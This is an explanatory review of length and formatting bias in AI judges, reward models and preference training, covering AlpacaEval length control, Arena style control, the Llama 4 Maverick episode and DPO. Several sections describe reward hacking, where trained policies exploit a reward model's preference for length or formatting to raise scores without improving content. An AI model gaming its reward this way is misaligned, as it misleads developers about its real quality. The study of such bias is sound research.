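Newer AI judges favour padded answers less than older ones did, though they differ. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was about 2.8 times as long, so the right verdict was a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter answers at −0.12. When Soumik instead cut one answer off partway in each of 25 pairs, every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

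Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama. When two texts had identical content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, they picked the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, against an average of 57% for two human annotators. Long answers often have more formatting, so a study that measures only length can confuse a preference for formatting with a preference for length.

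In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran a larger padding test on five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo padded an answer with redundant phrases. For example, a sum about the price of a pen ended with "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1".

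The 2026 judges chose the clearer answer less often when it was padded, by 10 to 19 percentage points depending on the judge, although the instructions said to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Lukassen and colleagues included for comparison, chose padded answers 9 to 13 points more often. Padding the less clear answer made little difference to the 2026 judges, but they hardly ever chose that answer even without padding, so this version of the test could not reveal a dislike of padding. Lukassen and colleagues count the judges' preference against padding as a bias. It could also be good judgement, since the clearer answer was better only in clarity and coherence, and padding takes away some of that advantage.

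Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on ordinary answers instead of padded ones. They used MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human verdicts, and correlated each judge's choices with the difference in length between the answers. No correlation exceeded 0.011. They warn that the result depends on one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring the bias. The result is also surprisingly low, because if longer answers to ordinary questions are sometimes better for being more complete, even a perfect judge should show some correlation. A value near zero could mean that length does not affect the judges' choices, or that a penalty for padding cancels out a preference for completeness.

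The padding in these tests added no facts, so the tests provide little evidence about whether current judges give too much credit for true but unneeded detail. Borisov and colleagues found this kind of excess in current chatbots.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

As long as judges rewarded length, anyone who used them to rank models had to correct for it. AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard that gives every model the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. In 2024 the win rate was easy to manipulate. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

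Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if the model and the baseline wrote equally long answers. They estimate it with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

P(model wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The three terms inside the brackets stand for the following:

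- **Model:** θ_m and θ_b are the overall strengths of the model and the baseline.
- **Length:** d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference. The coefficient φ captures how much the model gains by writing more. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous excess counts for little more than a large one.
- **Instruction:** γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

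After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability of winning for every instruction and average the results. Suppose the model and instruction terms add to −0.2, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 60%, compared with 45% without the length term.

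The regression estimates φ separately for each model, based on whether the model does better on instructions where it writes more than the baseline. A developer could exploit this by cutting the model's weak answers down to a few characters and leaving the strong ones whole. The short answers would then tend to lose, and the regression would attribute those losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the plain win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2% by penalising large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's strength before length.

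With the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when Dubois and colleagues asked it for shorter or longer answers. The correction also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, went from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Open models that had gone through preference training were among those that lost the most. Snorkel's version of the Mistral model, for example, fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say that this fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited AlpacaEval's bias.

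They also compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, correcting the judge for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Visitors may still care about length, because the correction would improve the match if they cared about it less than the judge did.

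### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the Arena do care about length. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, measured the effect in August 2024 and offered a corrected ranking. Arena scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, applied to whole models instead of single answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the same calculation:

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + γ₁ × z₁ + γ₂ × z₂ + …

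Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, either length in tokens or the number of headings, lists or bold passages. For length, it is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which LMSYS then rescales so that the features are comparable. Because of the division by the sum, a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the scores and the style coefficients together, so a model's score no longer includes credit for wins that its style can explain. Unlike AlpacaEval's method, this one uses the same length coefficient for all models.

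Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the votes between two equally good models. That edge is small in a single vote, but leaderboard scores are close enough together that it can change a model's rank. With style control, Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

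It is hard to say how much of this is due to length alone. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS corrected only for length and eight when it corrected only for formatting. LMSYS also acknowledges that length can accompany real quality, as in step-by-step reasoning, and the regression cannot separate this kind of length from padding. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to distinguish them.

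### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4, a family of open models. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Meta said that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the Arena, by then called LMArena. Meta released a different version of Maverick for people to download.

LMArena responded on 8 April that Meta should have made clear that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also tightened its policies, published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard. A few days later that version ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions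 and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental.

Longer answers probably helped Maverick, but they can't account for all of its success. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers in the published contests were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. As a rough estimate from LMSYS's coefficient, answers consistently one standard deviation longer than the opponent's would add about 43 points on the Arena's scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. But that figure comes from other models and earlier votes, and Meta changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the contests alone how many of Maverick's wins were due to length.

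LMArena's later *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends style control to emoji count and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. LMArena acknowledges that this analysis is still observational and that cheerful answers may also be better ones.

### What equal-length comparison leaves out

A fuller answer may be more useful to the reader, and a correction for length removes the credit for that too. Dubois and colleagues describe equal length as a simplifying assumption. Hu and colleagues object that this assumption gives misleading results because people value longer answers. They asked 25 people who work with language models in the tech industry to compare GPT-4's answers under different instructions with AlpacaEval's baseline. One prompt asked for rich detail, relevance and logic. The table gives win rates in per cent.

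| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human votes | AI judge | Length-controlled estimate | Human votes, opponent of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

The uncorrected AI judge was within about 5 points of the human votes each time, while the length-controlled estimate was off by 7 to 24 points and placed the answers people liked best slightly below the baseline. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. They propose AdapAlpaca, which has a separate set of baseline answers for each of five length ranges and compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same range.

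Their comparison is somewhat unfair to length control, which estimates the result for answers of equal length and isn't meant to predict votes on unequal ones. The last column of the table, with opponents of similar length, is a closer match. Against it, the errors shrink to between 2 and 10 points, except for concise answers from Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, where the estimate was still about 18 and 22 points too high.

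AdapAlpaca doesn't avoid the original objection either. The answers in the bottom row won 66.7% of the human votes against the usual baseline but only 58.9% against opponents of similar length, so their lead over 50% shrank by nearly half. We can't tell from the votes whether the lost part of the lead came from useful information or from an impression of thoroughness. Preferences can also be a poor guide to other qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of AI judges, found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

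Raw votes include everything people liked about an answer, so they are useful for predicting which assistant people will choose. A developer who wants to know whether training has improved a model or only made it wordier also needs a comparison at similar length. Hu and colleagues made both comparisons for the largest of the open Tülu 2 models, before and after preference training with DPO. Its average answer grew from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual baseline and by 7.0 points against answers of similar length, so most of the gain remained after accounting for length.

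## How reward models amplify a small preference for length

Raters' preference for longer answers is usually mild. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted words in four large sets of comparisons, some labelled by humans and some by GPT-4, and found that the preferred answers were on average 13% to 36% longer than the rejected ones. Yet a model trained on such comparisons can write more than twice as much as before. The most detailed account of this amplification is still the 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, which measured length in the comparisons, in the reward model's scores and in the final policy's answers.

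### Length at each stage of training

Singhal and colleagues used Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta. They trained a reward model and then ran PPO for each of three datasets: WebGPT (19,600 human judgements), Stack (100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (40,000 pairs of short chat replies written by a model).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
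| Comparisons that the reward model got right | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The correlations come from sampling eight answers to each prompt and comparing rewards with lengths within each set. Differences in how long an answer the prompts call for therefore can't produce the correlations by themselves.

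In the WebGPT data, raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time. But this dataset had the highest correlation between reward and length, and its answers grew the most. The growth on Stack looks modest mainly because the software cut answers off at about 256 tokens. The average was 257, which means that nearly every answer reached the limit.

One of the study's sample outputs shows that extra length can come with a real improvement. The question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added a long paragraph discussing the other options and wrongly explaining that a magnetic force between the two metals pushes them apart.

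### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

A correlation measures how consistently the reward rises with length, not how steeply. Suppose a reward model learned from WebGPT only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 0.557/0.443, or about 0.23 points. That bonus is small, but length would account for all the variation in the scores. The real WebGPT reward model learned more than this, but apparently not much more, since it predicted the raters' choices only about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer would.

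Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

p_policy(y | x) ∝ p_reference(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / λ)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a longer and a shorter answer, and the longer one scores 0.23 points more. At the study's λ of 0.04, the ideal policy writes the longer one e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300, times as often. With λ = 1, the ratio would be 1.26 to 1, the same as the split among the raters. Actual training stops well short of the ideal policy, so the real ratio at 0.04 would be smaller than 300. But even a reward model that reproduces the raters' mild preference exactly can produce a policy that nearly always writes the longer answer.

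The same formula magnifies a preference for correct answers, but length is easier to change than correctness. A 7-billion-parameter model can't learn much new chemistry from a few hundred updates, though it can learn to write longer answers. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that a policy can exploit formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

If this explanation is right, PPO shouldn't lengthen answers when the reward doesn't rise with length. Singhal and colleagues trained one such reward model on comparisons of harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest reply. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO with this reward did not make answers longer, though they did start to look strange in other ways. Since the algorithm was the same, this suggests that the reward caused the growth in the other runs.

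### How much of the reward gain comes from length

PPO raised the average reward on all three datasets. To find out how much of the gain came from longer answers, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each bucket.

Suppose answers are either short or long, and the starting model's short answers score 1.0 on average and its long ones 2.0. If 80% of its answers are short, its average score is 1.2. After PPO, short answers score 1.1 and long ones 2.1, but 80% of answers are now long, so the average is 1.9. The average score at each length rose by only 0.1, so about 14% of the total gain of 0.7 is independent of length, and the rest comes from the shift towards long answers.

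By this measure, 2.0% of the gain on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD did not come from length. Length therefore accounted for 98% of the gain on WebGPT and 73% on RLCD, although the study's text gives a range of 70% to 90% for the two. Length contributed less on Stack, possibly because the token limit left little room to gain reward by writing more, or because other features may matter more for technical questions.

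The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the answers before and after PPO barely overlapped in length, so few length buckets contained many of both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on a run with a stronger KL penalty, in which WebGPT answers grew only to 120 tokens. In that run, 15.1% of the reward gain was independent of length, so length still accounted for most of it.

The measure also counts any improvement that takes more words as a gain from length, so the 98% is not an estimate of padding. For example, if the policy learns to include a step it used to leave out, the answer moves to a longer bucket, and the measure attributes the reward for that step to length.

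A high correlation within a prompt has the same weakness. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score among answers to the same question, for each of six judges grading against a list of criteria. These are about as high as the correlations for Singhal and colleagues' reward models. But when one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's, the two models' average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). The judges gave credit for the criteria an answer covered, and longer answers to the same question tended to cover more of them.

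### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues next removed the reward model and ran PPO with a reward that ignored everything about an answer except its length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y) / L − 1|

The reward is highest at a target length L and falls as answers get shorter or longer than that. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. In a further control with no training, the starting model generated eight answers to each prompt and the longest was kept.

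AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated raters built from OpenAI's models, then compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the starting model. The table gives win rates, with average token counts in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
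| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the reward model on every dataset. On WebGPT, its answers were about half as long, so the extra 112 tokens in the ordinary PPO answers added roughly two points in the judge's evaluation.

Singhal and colleagues warn that the judge may itself be biased towards length, which could produce this result even if neither policy had improved. The untrained control, which picks the longest of eight answers, is a partial check. On WebGPT and RLCD, it gained little or nothing even though its answers were longer than those from the policy trained on length, so length alone can't explain the judge's preference on these two datasets. Length alone can explain it on Stack, where the control won 57% of the time.

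Surprisingly, a reward that ignores content can improve it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. A policy can reach the target length by repeating itself, but the starting model rarely writes that way, so repetition incurs a large penalty. Adding detail incurs a smaller one. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation, since their answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer but won less often. The study didn't test the idea more directly.

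The experiment shows that the reward models, trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, contributed little that the judge could distinguish from the effect of a one-line formula. It doesn't show that PPO's improvements were illusory.

### Why reward models learn length

The longer answer won only 56% to 63% of the comparisons, so the training data contained plenty of counterexamples. To see why length still came to dominate, Singhal and colleagues followed individual comparisons through training. For each one they recorded the margin, the score of the answer the rater preferred minus the score of the other. A large positive margin means the reward model strongly favors the rater's choice, and a large negative margin means it strongly favors the other answer. They trained the reward model for five passes through the data and averaged each comparison's margin over the last four.

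In most comparisons, the margin stayed close to zero, so the reward models never learned to tell the two answers apart. When Singhal and colleagues grouped the comparisons by margin, they found that the share won by the longer answer rose steadily with the margin. Raters had usually chosen the longer answer where the reward model confidently agreed with them, and the shorter one where it confidently disagreed.

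The confident mistakes are the best evidence in the study that the reward models were relying on length itself. If the models had been responding to completeness, they should have made fewer confident mistakes when a rater preferred the shorter answer. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where the smallest share of the reward gain was independent of length.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the reward model can learn no clear pattern from most comparisons, so the few with an obvious one, length, have a disproportionate effect on training. Their data fit this account but don't prove it, because any reward model that relies on length will have large positive margins where the longer answer won and negative ones where it lost. Length imbalance in the data isn't the whole cause, since the correlation between length and reward on RLCD stayed above 0.6 even after they balanced the comparisons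 by length.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a similar correlation in a reward model they trained on another dataset, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. When they used it to score 4,000 answers from an SFT model, longer answers tended to get higher scores. They describe length as a shortcut. Because length correlates with the qualities that raters value, a reward model that relies on it can do well on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. The weakness appears only when the policy begins to write answers unlike those in the data, and by then the policy's training depends on the reward model's scores.

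### Injecting a bias with a few hundred examples

Zhang and colleagues used formatting to test more directly whether a few easy examples can shape a reward model. They took the public dataset UltraFeedback and deleted every comparison in which an answer contained a list or bold text. Then they added a small number of new pairs. The two answers in each pair were the same except that one had the formatting, and that one always had the label "preferred".

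They trained reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each mixture and tested them on 200 pairs that also differed only in formatting. An unbiased reward model would favour the formatted version half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

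UltraFeedback yielded 71,600 comparisons before the deletions, so 0.14% is at most about a hundred pairs. That was enough to move the preference for lists from neutral to 71.5%. The preference for bold text was already 57.5% with no bold text in the preference data, so some of it must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the underlying Llama model.

The added pairs were unusually easy to learn from, because only formatting could explain their labels and no other comparison in the data contradicted them. In real data, answers that differ in length also differ in other ways, and many comparisons favor the shorter answer. The experiment also tested lists and bold text rather than length, so it supports the easy-example account of length only by analogy. But it shows that a reward model can learn a strong surface preference from a tiny part of its data.

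Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with both biases to train policies. PPO increased the use of lists and bold text more than ordinary DPO did. So did iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new answers from the policy and has the reward model rank them. One round of iterative DPO with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO with 60,000, and further rounds added more. In both PPO and iterative DPO, the reward model scores the policy's current answers, so once the policy uses a few more lists, it gets rewarded for them and uses even more.

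### Whether stronger reward models still do this

The study by Singhal and colleagues has clear limits. The models were small even for 2023, training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and the judge was simulated. The WebGPT reward model ranked answers differently from the raters in almost four comparisons out of ten, so its scores were a weak measure of quality regardless of any preference for length. Singhal and colleagues also tried a larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, but it was only slightly more accurate, and they don't report how its scores correlated with length.

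Some later experiments reproduced the growth with other models. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others the policy wrote for the same prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, reward tracked length so closely that by step 60 the policy was writing the maximum of 1,024 tokens. With PrefBERT, another reward model, reward tracked length less closely.

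Other recent reward models respond to length much less. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on a synthetic training dataset, used a reward model to choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The model chose the longest answer 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and its chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. The correlation between reward and length ranged from −0.06 to +0.17 on general instructions, with 64 answers to each prompt. The correlations averaged 0.10 in absolute value, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023.

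Part of that drop must come from the test, because the +0.17 belongs to an older reward model, based on DeBERTa, that has an obvious length bias. In a separate test by Fein and colleagues, this model couldn't distinguish correct answers to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones of similar length, but it often preferred the correct answer when that answer was much longer. The difference between old and new models is clearer when they choose among 64 answers to such problems. The DeBERTa model then had a correlation of 0.30, while the four newer ones were within 0.03 of zero. The developers of the newer models had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, in some cases so thoroughly that the models now give wordy answers lower scores.

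The policy's answers also grow less. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps of GRPO, using one of these newer reward models and no length penalty. The average answer went from 192 tokens to 204 (uncertainty range 194 to 212). This small increase fits the idea that a reward with little length bias produces little growth. But the developer had already instruction-trained the model, which may have lengthened its answers, and answers during the GRPO run couldn't exceed 256 tokens.

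Removing the length bias from a reward model doesn't help if the scoring method brings it back. Some developers now replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers nearly tripled in length during such training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and that answers to a set of health questions grew from 2,067 to 3,444. Longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria for including something, but length had essentially no relation to meeting the criteria for leaving something out. This is a correlation, and an answer that meets more criteria may well be more complete. But a rubric that mostly lists things to include gives the policy little incentive to leave anything out.

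## How DPO lengthens answers without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) usually lengthens a language model's answers, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. It trains the model on a fixed set of comparisons, much as one would train a classifier, and the model generates no new answers during training. So the model can't try out longer answers and earn higher scores for them, as it can with PPO.

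### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method. Its starting point is the objective that PPO uses, reward minus a KL penalty, and the known form of the ideal policy for that objective:

p*(y | x) = p_reference(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, written λ in the earlier formulas. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. Computing it would mean going through every possible answer, which nobody can do. But the formula also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

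R(x, y) = β × log [p*(y | x) / p_reference(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the policy in training in place of p* gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, where σ is the logistic function:

loss = −log σ(β × log [p_policy(y_w | x) / p_reference(y_w | x)] − β × log [p_policy(y_l | x) / p_reference(y_l | x)])

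Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The language model therefore serves as its own reward model, so fitting it to the comparisons changes what it writes.

Suppose β is 0.1 and raters prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 point. To fit that gap, training has to move the two log-probabilities apart by 10, which multiplies the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's by about 22,000. If each answer has 80 tokens and the change is spread evenly, each token's probability changes by only about 6%. But the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so many such small changes also affect answers that aren't in the data.

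### Twice the length from a 5% difference

Park and colleagues measured the effect in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the other set, which contained summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The preferred answers were 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones, but the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β, which weaken the penalty for moving away from the reference model, led to longer answers.

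Most of the growth in length came early. On the dialogue data with β at 0.1, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the preferred ones in the dataset, and the model's win rate peaked at the same point. Over the rest of the two passes, the answers kept getting longer and the policy kept moving away from the reference model, but the win rate didn't improve.

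Park and colleagues suspect that a model trained with DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which also raises its win rate with the GPT-4 judge, and then fails to learn subtler features of a good answer. When they added a length penalty to the loss (R-DPO), the win rate rose steadily through both epochs. This supports their explanation, but GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, so it is hard to say how much the standard DPO model had improved by the early peak in its win rate.

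The KL penalty does little to prevent this growth, because a small change to a model can double the length of its answers. Suppose a model has the same chance of stopping after every token. If the chance is 1 in 80, its answers average 80 tokens, and if it is 1 in 160, they average 160. The KL divergence of the second model from the first is only about 0.31, which lowers the reward by 0.03 points when β is 0.1. Answer length also doesn't depend only on distance from the reference model. Some of the R-DPO runs moved further from the reference model than an ordinary DPO run whose answers were equally long.

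### The implicit reward on the model's own answers

A DPO policy is by construction optimal for its implicit reward, so if the policy exploits length, that reward should favour length. Park and colleagues tested this and found little or no correlation between the implicit reward and length on the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset. On answers the trained policy wrote, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward, across runs with and without the length penalty.

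Those shares correspond to correlations of about 0.55 to 0.68, close to the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found for explicit reward models. The comparison is loose because Singhal and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, while Park and colleagues compared answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues reread the results and put the share at 19% to 37% in 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty. So the penalty shortened the answers but left much of the link between reward and length in place.

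Park and colleagues conclude that DPO, like an explicit reward model, scores familiar answers sensibly but scores unfamiliar ones by their length. Part of the link between length and reward could be arithmetic. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and the tokens a policy writes are on average ones that training has made more likely, so longer answers tend to get a higher total.

Beam search also suggests that DPO pushes a policy towards longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment on the Reddit summaries in which a DPO policy's outputs became much longer once the beam was wider than five, whereas wider beams had made outputs shorter in translation. An extra token can never raise a summed log-probability, so either the search corrected for length or training had made the policy very unlikely to stop early.

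### Why fitting the comparisons doesn't settle the rest

A policy affects DPO's loss only through how likely it makes the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Suppose one policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 50%, the rejected answer 5% and all other answers together 45%. Another gives them 1%, 0.1% and 98.9%. In both cases the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But the second policy nearly always writes an answer that no rater has compared with another.

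Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, prove a general version of this point. Under certain conditions, which conflicting preferences can satisfy, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to answers outside the data. They also demonstrate the problem in an artificial task, where a small network builds sequences by choosing among three options at each step. They first trained the network to imitate one sequence, then trained it on a single comparison between that sequence and another. DPO and two related methods made both sequences less likely and moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

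Similarly, in real training the probability of the preferred answers often falls along with that of the rejected ones, so other answers become more likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate improved at first as this happened and later declined, so the fall is not a fault in itself.

This argument doesn't explain why those other answers should be longer. One possible reason is that a slight preference for length can go unnoticed in the data but matter much more outside it. Suppose a classifier scores answers by their quality plus 0.01 points per token, and quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. The preferred Reddit summaries have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, so length would explain only 2% of the variance in their scores. Among answers with a standard deviation of 80 tokens, length would explain 39%.

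The dialogue data fits this account less well. Its answer lengths already had a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so a preference of that size should have been visible there. In dialogue, the implicit reward seems to work differently on the policy's own text, whether because of what the model has learned or because the reward is summed over tokens.

Other tests of how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar text have had mixed results. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compares implicit and explicit reward models based on Gemma-2B. The implicit one did consistently worse when the test switched from Reddit summaries to news summaries, or when the answers came from a different model. But in the original DPO paper, a DPO policy trained on Reddit posts beat a PPO policy at summarising news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to the human ones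 36% of the time, against 26% for the PPO summaries. These results don't strictly conflict, since a model can be poor at ranking other models' answers and still write good ones.

### Weaker models rely more on length

If models favor length because it is easy to learn, weaker models should depend on it more. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO and two related methods that use different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven values of β, which controls how far the policy can move from the reference model (the KL budget).

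Researchers fitted a regression of the log-ratio that defines the implicit reward on the length of the model's own answers, for each model size and at several points in training. Length explained much more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more when the KL budget was small.

The regression measures length's share of the change in the policy, not how much longer the answers become, so the result for small budgets doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' finding that answers were longest at low values of β, where the budget is large. When a policy can change only a little, most of that change may be in length. With a larger budget, answers can grow even longer while many other things change too. Rafailov and colleagues similarly suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, relies on simple features.

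They also found overoptimisation, with the win rate rising and then falling as policies moved away from the reference model. With large KL budgets, policies performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was less affected, especially with IPO. The usual training statistics would give a developer little warning, because neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons predicted the win rate well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports that DPO did worse when trained on a full dataset than on 100,000 samples from it.

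Length can't be the whole cause of this decline. When Rafailov and colleagues added the R-DPO penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its win rate still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the problem worse. The penalised model did better after a correction for length, but did worse than ordinary DPO when the KL budget was small.

### Larger models and different comparisons

Results from the larger Tülu 2 models partly fit the idea that weaker models depend more on length. Hu and colleagues found that most of DPO's gain for the 70-billion-parameter model remained when they compared answers of similar length, and they made the same comparison for two smaller versions.

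| Model size | Gain in win rate, usual baseline | Gain, opponent of similar length | Words per answer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 3.2 points | 283 |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points | 277 |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points | 267 |

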